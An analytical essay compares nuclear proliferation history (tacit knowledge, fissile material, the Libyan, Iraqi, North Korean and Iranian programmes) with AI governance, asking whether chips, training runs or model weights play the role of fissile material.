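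Production also involves judgement. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the 1995 article, quotes a description of weapons documentation as never "sufficiently exact to ensure replication". Plant workers learned to fill the gaps in their instructions. When a part was nicked or scratched, the plant reported it to the designers and asked whether it mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each type of weapon, whereas Joe's Machine Shop would have had nobody to ask.

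MacKenzie treats these witnesses' accounts with caution. Some gave them while arguing against a ban on nuclear testing, and all had an interest in seeming irreplaceable. They had also spent their careers on very compact weapons with little margin for error. He accepts that judgement may matter much less for a basic, bulky bomb like the one the three physicists designed. This largely explains how the figures of ten years of training and three person-years of work can both be accurate.

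So MacKenzie and Spinardi turned to the historical record, which includes an awkward case, Livermore itself. The laboratory opened in 1952 with a core of about forty people from Berkeley, including some twenty postdoctoral physicists. Those with clearances could read everything that Los Alamos had written down. Their first two bombs, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, and the first was so weak that it left its tower standing. Their first hydrogen bomb, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected yield, and they had no success until March 1955. In 1967, the same laboratory was judging whether three postdoctoral researchers could design a bomb on paper without any secret documents.

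Livermore's failure shows that a design can satisfy talented people with the best available documents and still fail when tested. It doesn't show that the three physicists' design would have failed too. Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and was trying new ideas, while the three followed the general approach of a bomb that had worked.

The Soviet programme is a better test of copying. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet designers decided that copying it was safest. This took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, first asked for 70 people, and an official asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had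 not substantially reduced the amount of experimental work.

Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos as members of its wartime mission. Some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". An early plan for the whole British atomic research establishment, including reactors, called for fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British took five years and changed the design along the way.

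These two cases are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries were also working to produce fissile material during those years. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the Soviet Union had to build an entire plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war. Britain had fewer resources for making material than the United States, and other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff. So the four and five years don't tell us how long it takes to relearn a design. The headcounts are better evidence, because they show that even people with a description of a working bomb had a great deal of work to do before they could test one.

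### How much of the objection survives

MacKenzie reports that programmes outside the United States typically had failures at some point, but their first tests all seem to have worked, even though most of these countries had no extensive personal contact with an earlier programme. This is the strongest evidence against his own argument, because if designers could learn the essential skills only from other designers, some of these newcomers should have failed at the first attempt. He accepts that it counts against a strong version of the view that bomb-making knowledge stays where it was created. He and Spinardi also concede that their research does not rule out somebody putting together a crude device reasonably quickly if they are prepared to take short cuts.

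Dennis sensibly concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but won't stop. He calls the lack of it a "show slower". Other governments can use the delay for diplomacy or sanctions. People can gain the experience they lack, so missing experience isn't a barrier in the way that having no plutonium is.

The barrier also falls over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Then manufacturers built that skill into a machine, which laboratories can now buy and train someone to run. He doesn't claim that anyone sells an equivalent machine for designing bombs. But ordinary industry has absorbed a lot of specialised skill since 1945, so an estimate of how much tacit knowledge a programme needs can go out of date.

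States can also acquire experience without another country's weapon designers. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful programmes almost always trained their own citizens, often sending the first generation to foreign civilian laboratories, and almost never recruited foreigners for important work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapon scientists would leave in large numbers for would-be nuclear states, but they didn't. If those states had no other way to get the skills, we would expect them to have competed for the scientists.

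Producing fissile material also takes tacit knowledge, which is a further problem for using tacit knowledge to argue that design is the hardest step. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers had everything they needed to make gas centrifuges, and still lost a significant number of them until they traced the failures to a small detail of how technicians handled the parts. This probably delayed them by weeks. The American centrifuge work that needed Gernot Zippe's help was a similar case with a longer delay. So the need for tacit knowledge makes every step harder, and doesn't obviously change which step is hardest.

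Selden, one of the participants, told Burkeman that audiences on their briefing tour had fallen into two camps. One had hoped that designing a bomb would be very difficult, and the other thought a schoolchild could do it in a garage. Selden disagreed with both. He said that obtaining the material "drives the whole project", but he always added that many people overstate how easy the design is, because there are thousands of ways to get it wrong and "you can't just guess".

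Selden is well placed to judge this, because he came to the experiment as a complete beginner and went on to make a career of designing weapons. His view also fits the evidence better than the popular version of the story does. The experiment showed that a few able physicists with time, computing support and a library can produce a plausible paper design for a first-generation bomb without access to secrets, although the design's yield is in doubt. Apart from Henry's staffing estimate for the weapon factory, it did not measure how much more work it would take to turn the design into a working weapon.

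## Countries that had the design without the material, or the material without the bomb

The three physicists at Livermore assumed they had plutonium. Governments have to obtain it, and some have had only a weapon design or only the fissile material. These cases are the closest we have to an experiment on which part is harder. If material is the barrier, a country with only a design should get stuck, and a country with the material should soon have a weapon.

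| | Has fissile material | Has made none |
|---|---|---|
| Has a design | South Africa from the late 1970s: built weapons, later gave them up | Libya until 2003, on paper: no weapon |
| Has no design that outsiders know to work | North Korea until at least 2006: first test largely failed. Iran: no known weapon | Iraq until 1991: no weapon |

Some countries don't fit neatly into these categories. A government can have design documents that it can't use. Iran's uranium is a step short of weapons grade, and outsiders don't know how far its design work has gone.

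### Libya and Iraq

Libya had its own centrifuge effort before it bought most of its programme from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Khan had copied centrifuge blueprints while working in the Netherlands, used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant, and later sold parts and drawings on the black market. The Libyan programme went undetected for about 16 years, according to a chapter by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014).

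The usual account is that Khan's network also sold Libya weapon design documents, so the table lists Libya as having a design. The political scientist Hymans (2012) writes in *Botching the Bomb* that Libya bought all the items in Khan's catalogue but, in the words of a 2005 US government report, could not "put them together and make them work". Muammar Gaddafi abandoned the project in 2003, and inspectors then found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

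Libya had a weapon design but made no fissile material and got no bomb, as we would expect if material is the hardest step. But this is a weak test, because Libya's programme couldn't even unpack its centrifuges. It would probably have struggled to use the design even if somebody had given it the uranium.

In 1981 Israel bombed Osiraq, a half-built Iraqi reactor. Hymans argues that the attack started Iraq's dedicated weapons project, though many people credit it with stopping an Iraqi bomb. Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and put him in charge, and for a while the work went well. In the mid-1980s Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over. He set scientists against one another, made them repeat finished work and demanded new technical approaches whenever progress seemed to stall. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge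 team, how long the first centrifuge would take to build. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one year. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the centrifuge broke on its first test run.

By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had spent $1 billion over ten years and had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Wood and colleagues add that Iraq managed to test a centrifuge just before the war, with help from several disaffected German engineers.

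Iraq also tried a short cut, using reactor fuel made of highly enriched uranium that it had legally bought in the late 1970s and that was under international safeguards. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Saddam ordered a crash programme to turn this fuel into a bomb. Hymans reports that the programme had badly stalled before the war ended. Iraq had the uranium for those few months but still needed people who could work with it, though the period is too short to show how a competent programme would have done.

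### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa had both the design and the material, and it built weapons. Kemp lists it, with the date 1977, among three countries whose first weapons used highly enriched uranium. In the usual account, a small weapons team worked alongside a much larger enrichment effort. If that's right, the proportions were similar to the Manhattan Project's, on a smaller country's budget. South Africa also worked on centrifuges in secret, again with German engineers. Kemp counts South Africa and Iraq as the only two countries that received foreign help good enough and early enough to give them a centrifuge capability sooner.

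North Korea is the best evidence that making a weapon can be hard even after a country has the material. US intelligence agencies estimated how much plutonium it had, assumed that making a weapon from it would be simple, and concluded that by the 1990s it had built one or two. Its first test, in 2006, essentially fizzled, and Hymans says that the second, in 2009, didn't work properly either. North Korea eventually built a working bomb, but a decade or more later than the agencies had concluded.

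### Iran's uncounted uranium

Iran has had a large stock of enriched uranium for years but has no known weapon. It received its first centrifuge blueprints in 1987, according to Wood and colleagues, and worked in secret until an outside group revealed the programme in 2002. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, but Iran has always denied seeking a bomb. In 2012 Hymans pointed out that Iran had taken 25 years just to start accumulating uranium enriched to 20 percent. Most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s had predicted an Iranian weapon by 2000, and officials later moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015.

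Iran's nuclear technology centre at Isfahan alone employs thousands of scientists, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press story from November 2025. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them, but that it didn't mean Iran had one.

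Nobody has checked that stock since the bombing of June 2025. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. In September 2025 the two sides agreed on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions. The 2026 war brought more strikes on nuclear sites. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but did not get into any other key site.

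The IAEA's latest report is from 13 November 2026. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors still can't verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg, or find another 8,599.6 kg of uranium at lower enrichment. Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The agency therefore doesn't know whether Iran has diverted any. Its 440.9 kg figure dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

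Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile had stayed near a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June 2025 but have never seen it. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains any nuclear material. The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded renewed access, saying the stockpile remains unverified, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (19 November 2026).

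Governments and inspectors count the material first partly because its production is easier to detect than work on the weapon itself. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that producing material usually requires large plants or gives off detectable emissions, while the final work on a weapon can take place in small, scattered laboratories. Governments and inspectors have therefore long treated material as both a constraint and a warning sign. Inspectors would have reason to start with the material even if the work on the weapon were harder, because they have little chance of seeing that work.

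Inspectors also have to keep counting the material, and the IAEA's own guidance calls for monthly checks on material like Iran's. In January 2026 Grossi warned that at some point he would have to say, "I don't have any idea where this material is" (Israel National News, *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point*). A recount may not fill the gap in the record. If inspectors return and find less than 440.9 kg, they will have to work out whether the bombing buried the rest or somebody moved it.

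### Kemp's case that material is no longer the barrier

Inspectors can only count material they know about. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could now build basic gas centrifuges without foreign help or controlled imports, and that a secret programme would be enormously hard to detect. If he's right, the countries that have fissile material can no longer keep others from getting it.

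Kemp begins by describing how much less work it takes to enrich uranium than it once did. In 1945 the largest enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people. By the 1960s, he writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. He adds that such a plant might have cost "as little as $20 million" in 2014, in a passage that *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces.

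His main evidence is a history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, which he summarises in the Sokolski chapter. Seventeen of them started with small, simple machines that export controls don't effectively restrict, and fourteen succeeded without foreign assistance. (Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, puts the number at thirteen.) The American and British programmes that started in 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff, and had a machine ready for mass production in about 15 months. The slowest independent effort, Australia's, took almost six years but never had more than six people. The average was about two years.

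An American report of February 1960 warned that the gas centrifuge could put the production of uranium-235 within reach of 20 to 30 foreign countries, according to a document summary by the Wilson Center.

Kemp also shows that outsiders have been bad at finding these programmes. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, but the United States learned of it only after the Soviet Union collapsed some 34 years later. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, American analysts were sure that it had no centrifuge technology, although it had been working on centrifuges since 1961. Intelligence agencies did better with countries that dealt with Khan, because they were already watching him. Kemp thinks Khan also often slowed his customers down by selling them incomplete instructions for a machine that was difficult to make. Closing the black market could therefore make future programmes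 harder to find and perhaps more likely to succeed, because they might work alone.

The number of countries is stronger evidence than the price, which is a guess and not a sum anyone actually paid. In the chapter, Kemp estimates that the machines for a small plant might cost less than $10 million. He takes the price at which a German firm offered a centrifuge in 1959, adjusts it for inflation and assumes that it covered the real cost of production. Iraq spent $1 billion on its whole programme and never had a working plant.

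The twenty countries are also an unusual group, because Kemp selected countries that had succeeded in acquiring centrifuges. Many of them, such as Germany, Japan, Sweden and the Netherlands, were rich and industrialised. Small teams there needed only a year or two, but the dispute is about countries like Libya. A country with a centrifuge ready for mass production must also still build a working plant, which Kemp considers a larger but technically easier job.

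### Why so many programmes failed anyway

Hymans had published figures two years earlier that seem to contradict Kemp. Seven countries launched dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten projects launched since then, three succeeded (presumably Pakistan's, South Africa's and North Korea's), taking about 17 years on average. Six failed, and Iran's was undecided when he wrote. If the technology had become so much easier, later programmes should have been faster.

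Hymans blames the slowdown on poor management. Most early nuclear states, even Stalin's Soviet Union, let their scientists work as professionals. Most states that tried later had weak institutions and rulers who relied on fear and greed, as Kamel did in Iraq. Hymans finds other explanations inadequate. The nonproliferation treaty became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, when governments expanded and began to enforce export controls, but the slowdown had started at least 20 years before. Military strikes had mixed results. Leaders lost interest in some projects, but in his view that was usually because the projects were already going badly.

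Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their figures suggest, since neither thinks technology is the main obstacle. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and named Libya and possibly Iraq as states that lacked this knowledge. He expects that lack to hold back only a small subset of future proliferators. If Hymans is right, it has held back most of the countries that have tried to build a bomb since 1970.

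Hymans's explanation is hard to test. He admits that the quality of a state's institutions is difficult to measure, and it's tempting to infer bad management from a bad result. China is an awkward case because it was poor and authoritarian but still built a bomb. He replies that the Communist Party's disciplined, Soviet-style bureaucracy kept Mao from interfering for just long enough. A review of Hymans's book on the Carnegie Endowment's website also credits Nie Rongzhen, the programme's gifted organiser, who was free to draw on his scientists' nationalism and professionalism. In Yugoslavia, by contrast, Tito ordered his generals to produce a bomb after India's 1974 test, but they never did.

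Bad management can also make export controls more effective. Kemp would keep the controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he thinks they help limit the spread of better centrifuges and of non-centrifuge routes to a bomb, and can make internal weaknesses worse in countries like Libya and Iraq. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, describes controls as a temporary hurdle, because they force a state to develop the technology and solve its problems itself. That might delay a good team by a year or two, but a team like Obeidi's might never finish.

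### Why Kemp turns to motives

Kemp bases his conclusion on the gap between how many countries could build a bomb and how many did. By his count, twenty had acquired centrifuges, but only nine have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021), the US Defense Department predicted eight new nuclear powers, for a total of twelve. If the ability to build nuclear weapons has spread this much further than the weapons themselves, most governments must have decided against them.

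Kemp told MIT News that most countries with the capability seem content to keep it in reserve. Many value their economic and security ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation, and many have come to see going without nuclear weapons as part of being a responsible state. In 2014, Jenkins counted only nine members of the nonproliferation treaty known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and all but two had abandoned it well short of a weapon. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that civil energy programmes increase a state's technical capacity to build weapons, but argues that people overstate the link between these programmes and proliferation.

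Kemp wants governments to focus less on restricting technology and more on the reasons states want the bomb, such as military threats and the desire for status. The argument is persuasive but incomplete, because a state needs a stronger motive when the bomb is harder to build. A state that only mildly wants a bomb may give up over a moderate difficulty that wouldn't stop one that fears attack. Some of the restraint that Kemp attributes to motives may therefore exist because fissile material is still hard to make.

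Motives are also hard to change. According to Kemp's chapter, political pressure worked on Taiwan and South Korea, which relied for their security on a country that opposed proliferation. It failed with Pakistan and Iran. Libya gave up its programme in return for relief from sanctions and better relations. North Korea accepted a similar bargain in 1994, but the deal didn't address the reasons behind its programme, and the programme later revived.

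### How much a few cases can show

Hymans's argument is based on seventeen programmes. If just two of the six failures had succeeded, the success rate since 1970 would have been five in ten instead of three in ten.

Governments that wanted a bomb went looking for what they needed, so history also doesn't show what would happen if countries received weapons material at random. The kind of government that wanted a bomb changed over time. By the 1980s, most stable, well-run countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or had a powerful ally, while those still trying included Saddam's Iraq and Gaddafi's Libya. Their poor record may therefore reflect who still wanted a bomb more than how hard it was to build. Sweden and Italy developed centrifuges and stopped there, so nobody knows how quickly they could have finished a weapon.

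The evidence may also omit secret projects, which could bias it in either direction. Undiscovered failures among small centrifuge projects would make Kemp's twenty successes look more typical than they are, while an undiscovered success would mean that Hymans's success rate is too low. Both are plausible, given how long the Soviet plants stayed hidden.

### Whether AI makes secret production easier

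Most of these programmes began before modern AI existed, and researchers have begun to ask how AI might affect such efforts. In *AI and atoms*, He and Degtyarev (2023) argued that industries already use AI to detect faults and tune complex processes, and that the same methods could make producing nuclear material cheaper and more efficient. They thought it was too late to control the algorithms, which are freely available, and proposed controls on sensitive data and computing infrastructure instead.

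Allison and Herzog worry more about general-purpose language models, which might supply expertise that a programme would otherwise have to recruit or build up through practice. They also discuss 3D printing, which could let a programme make more of its own parts in less conspicuous places and buy fewer from abroad. In their worst-case scenario, AI systems could rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. They acknowledge that little systematic research has been done on the subject.

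Allison and Herzog also cite another researcher, Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they have before. They answer that this time is different because AI is already in wide commercial use, so most states will have people who know how to work with it. That's a fair reply about skills, but it doesn't address the problem Hymans describes. Obeidi knew his centrifuge would take about two years but was afraid to tell Kamel the truth, so better technical advice wouldn't have helped him.

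AI could also help people find secret plants. Analysts already use it to search satellite images and flag suspicious purchases in trade records, and the IAEA is applying it to remote monitoring. Allison and Herzog expect AI and detection methods to improve at different rates, because commercial demand pushes AI forward continuously, while governments have tended to upgrade their detection methods only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991.

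To explore this race, they built a simple model that scores concealment and detection and subtracts one score from the other. They simulated several futures, from one in which AI's help to proliferators levels off to one in which it removes most of the remaining constraints. The gap depends on the growth rates they assume, and they present the model as a way to organise the problem rather than as a forecast. They think detectors probably still have the advantage, but the model isn't evidence for this because they chose its starting scores, 50 for detection and 20 for concealment, to reflect that view.

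## Which part of AI development could play the role of fissile material

Nobody has settled what AI inspectors should track in the way nuclear inspectors track fissile material. Some writers propose chips, while others would monitor training runs or secure the weights of trained models. Several doubt that AI has any equivalent of fissile material.

### Chips, training runs and weights

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can share without giving anything up, whereas computing power, or "compute", comes from physical objects. Large clusters of chips use a lot of electricity, their output can be measured, and some steps in making the chips depend on a single company. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of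 the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries.

In an appendix, they compare AI development with uranium processing. Miners produce ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or weapons material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model below or above some level of capability. In a footnote, they admit that the match is inexact, because training doesn't transform a chip the way enrichment transforms uranium. The chip does the processing, so it is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant.

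If chips are the counterpart of centrifuges, then the trained model they produce is the counterpart of enriched uranium. Tracking chips would then resemble export controls on enrichment equipment. Kemp thinks simple centrifuges escape those controls. Advanced chips are much harder to make, so controls on them might work better.

Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote the paper, shifts the emphasis from the chip to the training run in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Replying to critics who say that inspectors cannot handle intangible software, he accepts that a trained model is intangible but points out that training one takes expensive equipment and enormous amounts of power. Governments could therefore monitor the run, much as inspectors monitor centrifuges.

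Belfield would back this up with a treaty on chips. Article III of the nonproliferation treaty allows nuclear exports only to countries that accept safeguards, and he would likewise allow exports of advanced chips only to countries that regulate frontier training. Unlike uranium, chips go out of date within a few years, so a country couldn't stockpile them and then ignore the agreement. But the plan assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs, and Belfield concedes that it would be much less attractive otherwise.

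Others also defend the claim that the weights themselves are the dangerous material. NPSGlobal's *The Blind Spot in AI Governance* calls them the "fissile core" of AI and describes publishing them as a direct transfer of operational power. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton similarly says in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* that releasing the weights of large models is "crazy", because a malicious person can train such a model further for their own purposes. Balakrishnan and McIntyre, in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*, quote him comparing it to "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain. That comparison treats the model as the finished weapon, which assumes that turning it into an agent takes negligible work.

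According to Hatz, the strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 would secure both chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

### The case that nothing corresponds

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz reject all of these candidates in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Chips come closest, but Kahn and Horowitz cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China. They also expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, and note that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. If freely available models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most business and military purposes, states will have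 less reason to want the controlled chips.

They also argue that AI lacks a nuclear weapon's sharp threshold. Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This makes limits harder to set for AI than for nuclear weapons, where inspectors can use the amount of uranium needed for one bomb, which is fairly stable. Regulators have tried to set limits for AI by counting the operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets one threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects that this figure is static, while the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months.

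In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) agree that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, and would consider controls on who can build the most advanced models. But they object that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military uses, while a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

Both articles make the nuclear case sound simpler than it is. Whether centrifuges serve a peaceful or military purpose depends partly on how long the operator runs them. Kahn and Horowitz contrast AI with the "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials" of nuclear technology, but Kemp counted twenty countries that had acquired centrifuges. It would be unfair to reject chips or weights as the equivalent of fissile material for missing a standard that uranium doesn't fully meet either.

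### How the candidates compare

Six properties help governments control fissile material. Every nuclear weapon needs it, and it is scarce and slow to make. Inspectors can weigh it and check the result against records. It gives off radiation, which detectors at a border may pick up, although a small enrichment plant is easy to hide. Nobody can copy it, so a group with enough for one bomb must make or steal the same amount again to build a second.

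| Property | Advanced chips | Frontier training runs | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed every time | Mostly. Training takes thousands of chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer. | Partly. Every new frontier model needs a run, but a new holder of an existing model doesn't. | Yes. An agent needs a model, although its operator may only rent access to one. |
| Scarce | Yes, for now. They made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022. | Yes. Few companies have enough chips and money. | Only while every holder keeps them secret. |
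| Slow to make | Yes. The supply chain took decades to build. | Yes. The largest runs take months. | Only the first time. |
| Countable | Yes. Makers could number each chip and record every transfer. | Partly. Operations are countable, but regulators rely on developers' own figures. | No. Nobody can prove that a list of copies is complete. |
| Detectable | In bulk. Large data centres use a lot of power, but a crate of chips emits no radiation. | Partly. Power and network use can reveal training if the operator isn't hiding it. | No. A file emits nothing and can sit on ordinary storage. |
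| Impossible to copy | Yes. Another chip has to come out of a factory. | Mostly. A rival has to carry out its own run, though better methods make that cheaper. | No. Copying costs almost nothing. |

Chips are the closest match to fissile material, and the estimate of their scarcity comes from Sastry and colleagues. The entries for training runs depend heavily on technology that is only partly ready. Ansari reports that software can use signs such as power consumption and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other computing, with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator trying to disguise the work, and it becomes less accurate when several providers share a run. Electricity use alone isn't enough to identify training, because a climate simulation can use power in much the same way.

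A meter built into each chip could count operations directly, but Ansari thinks this still needs research. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips have one. More generally, he finds that the tools an international treaty would need most are the least mature. But he thinks that, like the IAEA's seals and cameras, they could be useful even if they can be defeated, as long as tampering leaves evidence.

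Model weights are the hardest part of AI development to control, even though they are what an actor ultimately needs. Chips are easier to control, but they belong to an earlier stage. Fissile material is both the essential ingredient of a nuclear weapon and something inspectors can count, whereas in AI the weights fill the first role and the chips fill the second.

### The copying problem

The design of a nuclear weapon is also easy to copy, but a copied design doesn't supply the material, as Libya's case showed. Sastry and colleagues cite this kind of evidence to argue that the spread of scientific information doesn't seriously undermine nonproliferation. They find "no obvious parallels" in the nuclear field to publishing a model's weights. Weights are expensive to make, like plutonium, but they can be sent as easily as a design, so someone with moderate skill in machine learning can download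 published weights and skip the computing that produced them.

A copy of a model's weights is also more useful than a copied blueprint. Soviet designers still needed years of experiments to reproduce the American bomb from Fuchs's description, whereas a copied weights file is identical to the original. Training the model may have required considerable tacit knowledge, but the person copying it needs only enough to run it.

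Copying would also defeat the accounting that nuclear inspectors rely on. When somebody steals uranium, the stock no longer matches the records, but copying a model leaves the original in place and the records still balance. A stolen model is also harder to recover than stolen uranium, because police who seize a hard drive can't know whether another copy exists.

Running a copied model still takes computing power, so the number of agents someone can run at once depends on their access to chips. Belfield lists both training and large-scale use of finished models among the activities that need advanced chips. Controls on chips could therefore limit a large operation even after the weights had spread, but they would do little about a small one. Sastry and colleagues concede that such controls can't reliably restrict the modest hardware needed to run a few copies of a small model.

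The model may still be the hard part of an agent to make. But because models can be copied, being hard to make doesn't imply being hard to get. That inference is much safer for plutonium.

### Whether secrecy can replace scarcity

If a company keeps the only copies of a model's weights on well-protected servers, an outsider might find them as hard to obtain as plutonium in a vault. Sastry and colleagues treat the ease of copying weights as a reason for strong cybersecurity and for acting before weights become widely available.

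Hatz summarises work by Toby Ord, who points out that Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security. Ord expects that key ideas in AI would leak even from a project as closely guarded as Los Alamos. His evidence is about ideas, though, which people can carry in their heads. Nobody can memorise a frontier model's weights, so they should be easier for a company to protect than Los Alamos's secrets were.

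Companies may not protect model weights well. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for AI developers. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a capable state would take the fourth or fifth. Security may have improved since, but it has to be very good because one failure can be permanent. A thief can give stolen weights to everyone, unlike stolen plutonium, which is limited in quantity.

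Secrecy also depends on developers wanting to keep their weights secret, and some publish them on purpose. Microsoft (2026) argues that open-weight models are part of the foundation of American leadership in AI because they make advanced AI more widely available, which is the danger in the nuclear comparison. AI Frontiers adds that companies may need their models to be widely used to make a profit.

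Governments haven't settled this either. *The Open Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 US rule that placed export controls on the weights of certain closed models but exempted models whose weights were public. Under that rule, a developer could need permission to send a closed model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for the whole world. The exemption makes some sense, since controlling the export of something anyone can download is pointless, but it meant the rule didn't cover public weights, where copying matters most.

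Even perfect security for a model's weights doesn't stop a rival from training an equivalent model. Sastry and colleagues expect the computing power needed for any given level of ability to fall over time, while the amount needed to reach the frontier rises. *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models lead the best open ones by about six months, and suggests that society could use this time to prepare for what open models will soon be able to do.

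So the reply has some force for the newest models, if their owners want to keep them secret and have the security to do it. It is weak over longer periods and has no force once a model is published. Secrecy seems to delay a model's spread by months, whereas governments have kept plutonium out of most hands for decades.

### What the comparison is good for

Hatz gives the best reason to keep using the nuclear analogy even if the closest counterpart of enriched uranium can be copied for free. Many of the 43 works in her review don't depend on AI having a fissile material. She sorts the works into four areas: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Some writers on domestic safety, for instance, borrow the principle from nuclear regulation that a developer must show that certain risks are below a set level. A regulator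 could apply the same principle to software.

Hatz finds that the analogy is also a source of concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any one state from trying to dominate. Their argument depends on whether rivals can sabotage each other's projects, and depends little on whether chips resemble uranium.

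In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead. One of the reviewed studies concludes that rivals would probably see an AI agreement the same way if it locked in one country's advantage. This is a problem for a treaty that restricts chips, because the United States and its allies control most of the supply. Belfield thinks his proposed agency would more likely begin without China, partly because China objects to the existing export controls.

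According to Hatz, the Baruch Plan is also useful because it shows that governments once seriously discussed giving an international body control of nuclear materials, so researchers can propose something as drastic for AI without sounding absurd.

Defending an analogy this way is risky, because almost any comparison can teach something by failing. We can learn that files are easy to copy without studying uranium. The nuclear case does add a reason to ask which stage of AI development a government actually controls, and how much work remains after it. We can't use it to predict how well a particular control would work on AI. Researchers in Hatz's review acknowledge that nuclear history is a single case that nobody can rerun under different policies.

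### What each choice would have governments do

A government that sees chips as the equivalent of fissile material would track them. Belfield suggests a basic registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It would follow each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. A coded signal sent to a chip might also help confirm its location, because a slow reply would suggest that somebody had moved it. Such a system could reveal a secret data centre, but it could not detect a person who had downloaded a model.

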